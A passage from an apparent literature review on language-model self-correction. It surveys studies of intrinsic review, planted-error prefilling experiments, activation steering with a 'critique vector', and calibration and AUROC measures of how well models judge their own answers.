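Game of 24 is the odd case because GPT-4 judged answers fairly well, yet its score didn't rise. It seldom solved these hard puzzles, and the loop ended as soon as it accepted a solution. A checker that is decent on single answers can be too unreliable when the solver needs many attempts. For example, if it had a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it would accept at least one of 15 wrong answers about 79% of the time.

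Replacing GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that is always correct raised the colouring score to 38%. Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without feedback, and having the program pick out a correct answer, gave 40%, so most of the gain came from repeated guessing. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, but their Blocksworld results don't fit this. GPT-4 solved 60% of those problems when it was told only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when the program identified the first faulty step.

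### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, studied finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

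Five models had to name the step containing the first mistake in a solution, or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 53%. With one prompting method, it scored 91% on the swapped-objects task and 10% on logical deduction, so an average is a poor guide to its accuracy on a given task. Models also raised more false alarms when the prompts went through a solution one step at a time, probably because each extra question gave them another chance to report a mistake.

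Only PaLM 2 judged its own work, and its best average was 25%. GPT-4 marked another model's solutions, so its score doesn't measure how well it reviews its own. Fronsdal's study has the same limitation.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. They cut the solution just before the faulty step, had PaLM 2 generate a different step, and let it continue from there. On the swapped objects task, this fixed 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when they cut the solution at a random point. On the other tasks, cutting at the true location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as cutting at a random one. They conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck.

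The procedure also made 7% of right answers wrong on the swapped objects, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a mistake. Tyen and colleagues calculated that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. Human annotators had located the mistakes, so poor detection cannot explain the fall. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 87%, but the exact figure is uncertain because the 7% is only three answers out of 45.

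They then trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, each time training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat the large version, which had only three examples in its prompt, on four of the five tasks. On the swapped objects, the small model scored 38% and the large one 18%. This result fits Claim 1, since training improved mistake-finding on tasks outside the training data, but counts against Claim 2, because the small model presumably understood the tasks less well than the large one.

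*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when they were given a correct reference solution. The models did not need to solve the problem themselves, so a lack of solving ability cannot be the whole explanation.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this early literature up to May 2024. They found no major study in which reviewing its best answers helped a model improve them on general tasks under fair conditions. In some of the successful studies, the models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. In others, researchers had trained the models to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples. The rest used tasks that are unusually easy to check. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, for instance, the model can check each name separately.

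Kamoi and colleagues conclude that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only for exceptional tasks. They count Game of 24 among these, since it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24, but GPT-4 gained nothing from reviewing its answers there. An easy check doesn't help if the review process still accepts wrong answers. They also warn that most studies of intrinsic self-correction used simple review prompts, and ask anyone reporting a failure to show that the prompts were strong. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts on two of their models, which is an improvement on a single prompt but not a thorough search.

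*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024) reports self-correction failures on simple factual questions as well as on complex decisions. If a lack of deep understanding caused these failures, we would expect them mostly on hard questions. Something besides difficulty therefore contributes to them, and the review prompt is an obvious candidate.

### Wider tests, and a puzzle about stronger models

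In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and programming questions. Their conclusion is more optimistic, though the results evidently depend on the method. One of the better methods was Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), in which a model writes questions that test its draft, answers them and then revises the draft. Averaged over several models, CoVe raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to 92%. The procedure that Huang and colleagues had borrowed raised accuracy on GSM8K by half a point and lowered it on CommonSenseQA by almost four points.

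The largest gains are the least convincing. CoVe raised average accuracy from 19% to 37% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would give 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first prompt worked badly or that the scoring missed many answers. In either case, a second prompt could improve the score without the model detecting any errors.

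Tie and colleagues also measured f and b directly, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reviewer. On HotpotQA, CoVe fixed 52% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. But Claude already answered 88.3% of the questions correctly, so review at those rates would raise its accuracy only to about 88.5%. On GPQA, review fixed just 32% of wrong answers and spoiled 8% of right ones, yet those rates would raise Claude's accuracy from 32% to 51%. These projections are rough because the answers under review came from several models. They still show how a model can review well and barely improve its score when most of its answers are already right.

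They also found that reasoning models gain little from extra review, and suggest that such models already correct themselves while reasoning. That may be true, but we would expect small gains from the arithmetic anyway. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, began at 95% on GSM8K. To improve, it would have needed to fix a share of its wrong answers more than 19 times as large as the share of its right answers that it spoiled.

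Li found that DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems, far more than the other two models, but repaired only 17% of its errors, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. When each model classified its own errors, calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. Li concedes that a model may classify its own errors poorly.

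The paradox rests on DeepSeek repairing five of its 30 errors, and the gap between its repair rate and GPT-3.5's could easily be chance. Even if the gap is real, it may reflect which problems each model got wrong rather than how well it corrects itself. Suppose both models initially get the same 30 of the 500 problems wrong, and each repairs five. GPT-3.5 also gets 138 easier problems wrong. If it repairs 40 of those, its total is 45 out of 168, or the 27% that Li reports. DeepSeek solves those easier problems the first time, so they don't count toward its repair rate. Its rate would therefore be lower even though the two models are equally good at repairing the hard problems.

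One could test this by comparing the models only on problems that both got wrong, or by having each repair the other's solutions. Li reports neither test. Song and colleagues found that stronger solvers' mistakes are harder for a judge to spot, which makes the explanation plausible.

After up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 had repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. These results call for similar caution, since Li again started only from wrong solutions and a change could not make a correct answer wrong.

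Differences in prompt wording also weaken Li's separation of detection from repair. To test detection, Li asked the model for a verdict on "this solution to a math problem", without mentioning who wrote it. To test repair, Li told the model to verify "your previous solution and correct any errors". The repair wording may have made Claude 3 Haiku more critical, which would help explain how it repaired more errors than it recognised.

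Other experiments have found that models can correct an answer without identifying what was wrong with it. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), models revised answers that involved stereotypes about gender, age or nationality. They correctly diagnosed the stereotype in no more than 67% of the successful revisions. A model can learn what an acceptable answer looks like and produce one on request without making that diagnosis.

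### Breaking the reasoning into steps

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* presents a method called Thought-ICS, which builds on the cut-and-continue procedure that Tyen and colleagues used. But in Thought-ICS, the model has to find the error itself by picking the first faulty step from a numbered list of its thoughts.

The researchers tested eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. They counted a model as having located its error if the text left after cutting the solution at that point contained no mistake. The models succeeded in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, when the solution was divided into numbered thoughts. They succeeded in 17% to 67% when they had to quote the faulty passage from the same solution written as continuous text. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach a right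 answer when they continued from an error-free beginning. The reference locations came from three Claude models, so these figures measure agreement with stronger models, which may be wrong.

Numbering the thoughts adds no mathematical knowledge, so if it helps models find their errors, part of the earlier failure came from the format of the task. Claim 3 depends on the inference that a model that fails to locate an error understands the problem poorly, and this result would weaken that inference. But larger models were still better at locating errors, so capability matters too.

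Without an oracle, the models had to decide for themselves which solutions needed correction. Across all rounds they objected to 76% of wrong solutions and 25% of right ones. They could often tell the two apart, but the procedure fixed only 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the right ones. At those rates, review raises a model's accuracy if it starts below about 73% and lowers it if it starts above. The models often objected to a wrong solution without fixing it, so detection can't have been the only bottleneck.

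The models also became worse at recognising right answers over successive rounds, which the researchers interpreted as a decline in self-verification. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, because a right answer leaves the loop as soon as the model accepts it. The right answers in later rounds therefore belong to questions on which the model has already rejected at least one answer, and these are likely to be the questions it judges least accurately.

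### Where newer models do correct themselves

The broadest recent evidence of intrinsic correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks chosen because review might plausibly help. One was satisfiability (SAT), an NP problem like map colouring, in which the model must find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every part of a logical formula. The tasks also included BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

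They report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, from which one can work out f and b:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 35% | 50% | 6% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 79% | 68% | 0.5% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
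| Claude Haiku 4.5, Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 35% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 39% | 11% | 8% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 84% | 25% | 3% | 85% |
| Mistral Large, Last Exam (multiple choice) | 9.5% | 10% | 63% | 12.5% |

The SAT results are the clearest evidence in these experiments against Claim 3. All five models improved substantially or reached 100% without outside help, and they changed very few right answers to wrong ones. A model that ignored its first solution and solved each formula again would probably have made more of these changes. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had rejected 96% of correct colourings, on a problem whose solutions are similarly easy to check. The SAT results also count against Claim 2, since Mistral Large could usefully check solutions to problems that it usually failed to solve.

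These results don't support Li's paradox either. On SAT, the model with the lowest initial accuracy fixed the smallest share of its errors, and the model with the highest fixed all of them. On the multiple-choice part of Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed about as large a share of its errors as any other model, but on the open-ended part it fixed only 9%, the lowest of the five. How well strong models appear to correct themselves seems to depend on which problems they got wrong at first.

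Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 solved similar shares of the Extra Hard multiple-choice questions but reviewed their answers very differently. Claude's f and b lie almost exactly on the break-even line, which is where they would be if it had tried every question again. DeepSeek changed far fewer answers and was better at choosing which ones to change. Claim 1 predicts differences like this between equally good solvers, but one pair of models on one set of questions is weak evidence for it.

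A rise in accuracy may be weak evidence that a model can correct itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mistral Large gained three points while changing 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones. It had so few correct answers to begin with that nearly any revision would raise its score.

To find out what kind of task benefits from review, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate the Extra Hard tasks on how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they demand. Tasks gained more from review when their answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65) and when they demanded more reasoning (0.54). Movie recommendation scored low on both and gained little or nothing. These results agree with Kamoi and colleagues that easy verification matters, but more tasks now seem suitable than in 2024.

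Part of the improvement may come from extra thinking time. Stav and colleagues compared review only with a single first answer and did not test whether a majority vote or a longer first attempt would have done as well. The study shows that some models can correct themselves on some tasks, but it does not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can, because it predates them.

### The request as a hint

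In all of these experiments, the request for review is itself some evidence that the answer is wrong, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and people rarely ask "are you sure?" about an answer they are happy with. A model that changes a correct answer may be responding sensibly to the request, but the experimenter will record a failure of self-correction.

The wording of the review prompt makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. With Llama-2 they compared three milder prompts on GSM8K, where 62% of its first answers were correct. After one round of review, accuracy fell to 43.5% when they told the model that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and asked for serious problems, to 46.5% when they asked it to determine whether the answer was correct and find the problems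 if not, and to 58% when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. Rephrasing the prompt therefore removed most of the loss in accuracy. However, the prompt that did best on GSM8K did worst on CommonSenseQA, at 24%, so none of the three was a neutral wording for both tests.

A change of prompt may make a model more likely to reject its answers without making it any better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *S²R*, a 2025 study of training models to verify themselves, compared two ways for Llama 3.1 8B to check its answers to competition problems. When the model solved the problem again, it recognised 87% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. When it looked for confirmation without solving the problem again, it recognised 77% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. By the revision formula, the first method suits a model that is usually right, and the second suits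 one that is often wrong.

The same study found that models tend to solve the problem again even when the prompt tells them not to. This matters for Claim 1 because an experimenter who asks a model to check its answer may be measuring a second attempt instead. The model might lack a separate checking process, or it might have one and not use it.

A model can also treat a request to review its answer as an order to change it. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out certain words. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clue, its score fell. It replaced the clue in about 99% of turns, which is too often for the decision to reflect a judgement about the clue.

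One way around the problem is to study corrections that nobody requested. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, and recorded separately whether an agent recognised an error and whether it recovered. In one case, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It recognised the problem at the next step and later reopened the airline's site to resume the search. Nobody had asked it to review its work, but the page it saw after the mistake may have alerted it. Experimenters who want to remove that help too can insert mistakes of their own into a model's reasoning and see whether it objects.

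## Experiments that plant errors in a model's reasoning

A language model writes an answer one word at a time, and each new word depends on all the text before it. An experimenter can therefore write the beginning of an answer with a mistake in it and let the model continue as if the text were its own, a technique called prefilling. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) measures recovery by comparing a model's accuracy after a bad beginning with its accuracy when nobody interferes. A model that always recovers is equally accurate in both cases.

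Planting errors avoids some problems with review experiments. The experimenter knows where the mistake is and doesn't have to request a review, so the request can't hint that a mistake exists. The experimenter can also show the model the same mistake both in its own answer and in someone else's. If the model corrects it only in someone else's answer, it evidently has the knowledge to get the answer right, so something other than a lack of knowledge must explain why it didn't correct its own.

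### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used three sets of problems. The easiest contains 286 questions such as "What is 1 + 1?", each with a wrong answer already given. The second contains 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and the third contains 448 harder mathematics solutions with real errors by other language models. Tsui placed each error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and counted a success if the model ended with the right answer. The comparison gives what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

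blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers equally well in both cases has a blind spot of zero. One that recovers only from the user's errors has a blind spot of 100%. Across 14 open models without training in long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Their average accuracies were:

| Problem set | Error in the model's own answer | Error in the user's message | Own answer, followed by "Wait" |
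|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Real errors by other models | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The trivial questions give the clearest evidence, because a poor grasp of arithmetic can't plausibly explain failures on them. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, recovered on only 0.4% of them. On harder problems the blind spot can mislead, because it is a ratio. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on the third set, but it reached the right answer in only 18% of cases even when the error was the user's.

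The last column of the table shows the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3% with no further training. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The example answers people write for this stage are usually polished. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". The median example had none in the ordinary instruction datasets, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Part of that gap must exist because reasoning examples are much longer, and "however" often doesn't introduce a correction. But reasoning models also had small or even negative blind spots, and a short round of training on reasoning examples removed most of the blind spot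 in one model.

Tsui concludes that the models have the ability to correct these errors but do not activate it. If so, their failures are not evidence for Claim 3, which attributes such failures to a lack of understanding. The argument is strong for the trivial questions but weaker for harder problems, because a model replying to a user can ignore the faulty solution and solve the problem from scratch. If Claim 2 is right, solving the problem this way would not be enough to show that the model can check a solution.

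The "Wait" result is limited in a different way because every trial contained an error, so Tsui could not measure how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. The result shows that the models can repair an error once something makes them reconsider, but not that they can tell when to reconsider.

As Tsui acknowledges, moving an error to the user's message also changes both whose error it appears to be and whether the model is starting a new turn. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of whose error it appears to be. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's thoughts and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other trials they also repeated the statement, character for character, as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note from the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the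 model explicitly rejected the statement.

On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never named the mistake when the planted statement appeared only in its own thoughts. When the statement also appeared as a memory note, the model named the mistake in 87% of cases. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the labels that placed the statement outside the model's thoughts raised this rate significantly. Repetition alone might have drawn attention to the statement, so Chen and colleagues also repeated it inside the model's own thoughts. With Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the rate by only 7 percentage points, far less than the memory label did. Warning the same model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to name the mistake.

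The researchers tested each combination on 30 problems, picked because the model had failed to correct the planted statement on its own. The choice of measure matters more for interpreting the results. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false statement, and when Chen and colleagues scored final answers instead, the labels made no significant difference. Much of the effect therefore concerns whether a model points out an error. Chen and colleagues say the models lack "addressability", meaning they have not learned to treat a statement in their own thoughts as something they can name and reject.

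The label can also affect the answer. In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B normally solved, the model adopted a false statement about 83% of the time when it was planted in the model's own thoughts, compared with at most 3.3% when the same statement came from an outside source.

### Recovery within a single answer

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, altered the text, for example by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model then finished the solution with no indication that the text had been changed.

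| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 59% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 85% | 54% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% | 86% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

Only the last two are reasoning models, but some of the others also corrected themselves openly. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered text had 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and changed the rate to $12. Silver and colleagues infer that training for long reasoning amplifies an ability that ordinary models already have.

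The two 70-billion-parameter-class models failed on more than half of the altered GSM8K problems, so these results are compatible with Tsui's. Both studies also suggest that capability matters, since the models under 30 billion parameters recovered far less often than the larger ones. That comparison mixes model families, so size may not be the cause.

DeepSeek-R1, which appeared less than a year after Fronsdal's post, lost only 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500. For planted errors of this kind, it comes close to the reliable correction that would refute Claim 3. QwQ depended more on familiar text. When it had to continue an altered beginning written by another model, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66% to 24%, even though its mathematical knowledge was the same in both tests. Apparently the other model's style did not trigger its usual self-examination.

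An altered solution can also reach the right answer without any correction, if the altered detail doesn't affect the answer. Silver and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. It might be one reason models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, even though MATH-500 problems are harder.

### Corrections that do not appear in the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning and then a final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the two separately. For each problem, they had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of reasoning and end it with an arithmetic error. They then gave these openings to Qwen3-4B and to three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

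In one example problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from this error, calculated that 10 eggs were left and ended its reasoning at $20. In its final answer, however, it gave 3 + 4 as 7, the remaining eggs as nine and Janet's earnings as $18, which is correct. The model did not mention a mistake in either its reasoning or its final answer.

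The most common outcome for the R1-type models was silent recovery, in which the final answer is right even though the reasoning ended wrongly. This happened in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of MATH500 cases. On GSM8K, these models corrected the error in the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases. It recovered silently in 20% of GSM8K cases. For its silent recovery rate on MATH500, the paper gives two different figures, 10.8% and 5.8%.

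Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and tested two simpler explanations. One was that the models might have memorised the answers, since both collections are public. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names, numbers and settings. Silent recovery stayed common, at 49% for Qwen3-4B and 69% to 72% for the R1-type models, so memorised answers can't explain it.

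The other possibility is that the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this in two ways. They removed the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from, and they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The rates of silent recovery were:

| Model | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, question removed | GSM8K, "Based on my thinking" | MATH500, standard | MATH500, "Based on my thinking" |
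|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 55% | 41% | 32% | 41% | 36% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 62% | 55% | 58% | 33% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 67% | 63% | 54% | 32% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply ignore the reasoning. That is fair for GSM8K, where most of the recovery remained when the prompt tied the models to their earlier reasoning. On MATH500, the two larger models lost over 40% of their recovery under that prompt, so ignoring the reasoning may explain a good part of the effect there.

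Neither test rules out that the models redid the sum without noticing the error. In the example with the question removed, the reasoning still says that Janet eats three eggs and uses four more, which is enough to add them up again. The result of another variation also fits this explanation. When the researchers ended the reasoning right after the planted error, Qwen3-4B's silent recovery on GSM8K rose from 20% to 81%. The model could no longer correct the error openly, and it had no further wrong steps to copy. Recalculating would produce this result whether or not the model had detected the error, so silent recovery alone is weak evidence for the separate checking process of Claim 1.

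### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a trace of error detection inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over the final answer in runs with a planted error and silent recovery, then did the same for ordinary runs with correct reasoning on the same GSM8K training questions. Both kinds of run ended in the right answer. The researchers subtracted the second average from the first and called the result the critique vector.

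The words that this vector makes most likely included "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B. Chinese words for "but actually" also ranked high. These words are consistent with a signal of disagreement, but such a signal would also appear if the model had merely registered that its new answer differed from its earlier reasoning.

The vector might also just reflect the presence of faulty text. To test this, Phan and colleagues took a linear probe (a simple classifier) they had trained to tell the two kinds of run apart and applied it to runs in which the model had failed to recover. It labelled 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with at least 98% of the real recoveries. A probe that responded only to recovery should have labelled almost none of the failures that way, so this one was probably responding partly to faulty text, though the researchers treat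 64% to 68% as close to chance. A new probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated recoveries from failures well. But it used activations from when the model was writing its final answer, so it may have detected the result of a correction rather than its cause.

Steering tests this more directly by changing the activations. Adding the critique vector while Qwen3-4B worked on GSM8K problems with planted errors raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Accuracy moved in the same directions in the other models.

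Adding the vector also helped the models find errors in solutions written by others. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first error, and by 1 to 7 points on the worked solutions that Tyen and colleagues collected. If the vector had only made the models report errors more often, they would also have raised more false alarms. Phan and colleagues saw some of these, mainly from Qwen3-4B, but the combined score for right and wrong solutions rose for all four models. For comparison, they steered with the models' own representation of the word "wrong", which had small effects in no consistent direction.

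These results give Claim 1 some support, since one adjustment to the activations changed both recovery and error-finding. The effect on ordinary problems was much smaller. On two sets of 30 competition problems, adding the vector helped each model solve at most two more problems per set. On MATH500, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. Qwen3-4B gained 5 points on GSM8K, but from a starting accuracy of 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the 96% the same paper reports for this model elsewhere. So steering that works well on planted errors seems to do little about the errors models make themselves.

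### Planted errors compared with natural ones

Phan and colleagues also scored the reasoning and the final answers of the same four models when nobody had planted an error. They report silent recovery as a share of all problems, which makes it look rarer than it is, because the models seldom reasoned wrongly in the first place. R1-8B's reasoning ended wrongly on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and its final answer was nevertheless right on 1.9%. It therefore recovered in about 11% of the cases where it could have. The same calculation for all four models gives:

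| Model | Recovery after a planted error, GSM8K | Recovery after a natural error, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | about 35% | 5% |
| R1-8B | at least 55% | 11% |
| R1-14B | at least 77% | 7% |
| R1-32B | at least 74% | 9% |

On MATH500, the natural recoveries amount to about three answers across all four models.

The kind of error explains only part of this large gap. Planted errors appeared in every problem, including the great majority that these models normally solve. Natural errors appear in problems that a model finds hard, where a second calculation is also more likely to fail. The table also leaves out any slip that a model corrected before its reasoning ended, because that reasoning ended correctly.

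Tsui's results for natural errors show a similar drop. Tsui collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10% on one collection of its own errors, compared with 65% for planted GSM8K errors in a user's message. Tsui treats the natural figures as a minimum, since a different presentation might bring out more corrections. Even so, the blind spot explains little about the mistakes these small models make unprompted, though it does explain why a model lets "1 + 1 = 3" stand. Claim 3 could still be true of these models on problems where they make such mistakes.

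Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted and natural errors on the same types of problem. They trained three small models to recognise and correct planted errors in four-digit multiplication and small sudokus. They then tested the models on new planted errors, and on natural errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones.

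The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and had their error generator produce 10,000 candidates for each error. At least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched a candidate. The models had therefore trained on the right kinds of mistakes but still missed them in the places where a model naturally makes them.

Fleming and Daw's framework suggests why planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. A planted error comes from outside, so the model may have given those words a low probability, which is enough to reveal the error. The model usually gave its own errors a high probability, so the same signal will not reveal them. Wu and colleagues saw a similar problem even after successful detection, when their models sometimes reported a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

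A first-order account can therefore explain why models catch planted errors more easily, without assuming a separate evaluation. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations may have been too easy to spot, and suggest planting wrong words to which the model gives a high probability. Planted errors also tend to be slips in arithmetic or copying, while Li proposes that stronger models mostly make deeper errors. If so, experiments with planted errors will overstate self-correction most for the strongest models.

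Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, avoided this problem by studying errors that the models made themselves and planting only doubt. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in steps and stated their confidence after each one. Theron used only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, so every failure was on a problem the model was able to solve. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution, which gave about 2,000 natural errors.

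The models' stated confidence hardly changed at errors, still averaging at least 95% at the step containing the first one. It dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and at fewer than 2% in the other models. Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the step containing the first error with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Using 10% instead of 95% raised the share of errors that the models went on to correct by 4 to 22 points, depending on the model.

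Placing the same low figure after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 23 points. Tsui's test of "Wait" could not reveal this harm. These models could often repair their own errors when something else prompted them to doubt a step, but they also reacted to misplaced doubt, and their stated confidence gave almost no indication of which steps to doubt.

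## Measurements of how well models judge their own answers

Theron found that models' stated confidence barely moved at the steps where they went wrong. Psychologists have long collected similar ratings from people by asking a question, recording the answer and then asking how sure the person is. People don't revise their answers in this method, so it measures monitoring but not control. Researchers can also use it to test Claim 1 statistically, by checking over many questions whether skill at judging answers varies separately from skill at giving them.

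### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

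The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right answer rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the ratings carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 means they separate right from wrong perfectly.

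Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A outputs a confidence of 80% for every answer, while Model B outputs either 90% or 60%.

| Model and rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, "80% sure" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Model B, "90% sure" | 70 | 5 | 93% |
| Model B, "60% sure" | 10 | 15 | 40% |

Model A has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Model B is less well calibrated, with an error of 0.075, but its AUROC is 0.81. Someone with time to recheck 25 answers could choose those that Model B rated at 60% and find 15 of its 20 errors. With Model A they would have to choose at random and find five errors on average.

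Discrimination matters more than calibration for the three claims, because a model that corrects itself has to decide which answers to reconsider. Poor calibration is also easier to fix from outside the model. Anyone who knows Model B's record can read its "60%" as "40%", but relabelling Model A's ratings would not make them useful.

### Correcting for skill at the task

A model's AUROC depends partly on how good it is at the task, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that it is good at judging itself. Psychologists separate the two skills with signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a noisy reading compared with a threshold. Suppose a model must say whether sentences are positive or negative. Its hit rate is the share of positive sentences that it calls positive, and its false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Its skill at the task is

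d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

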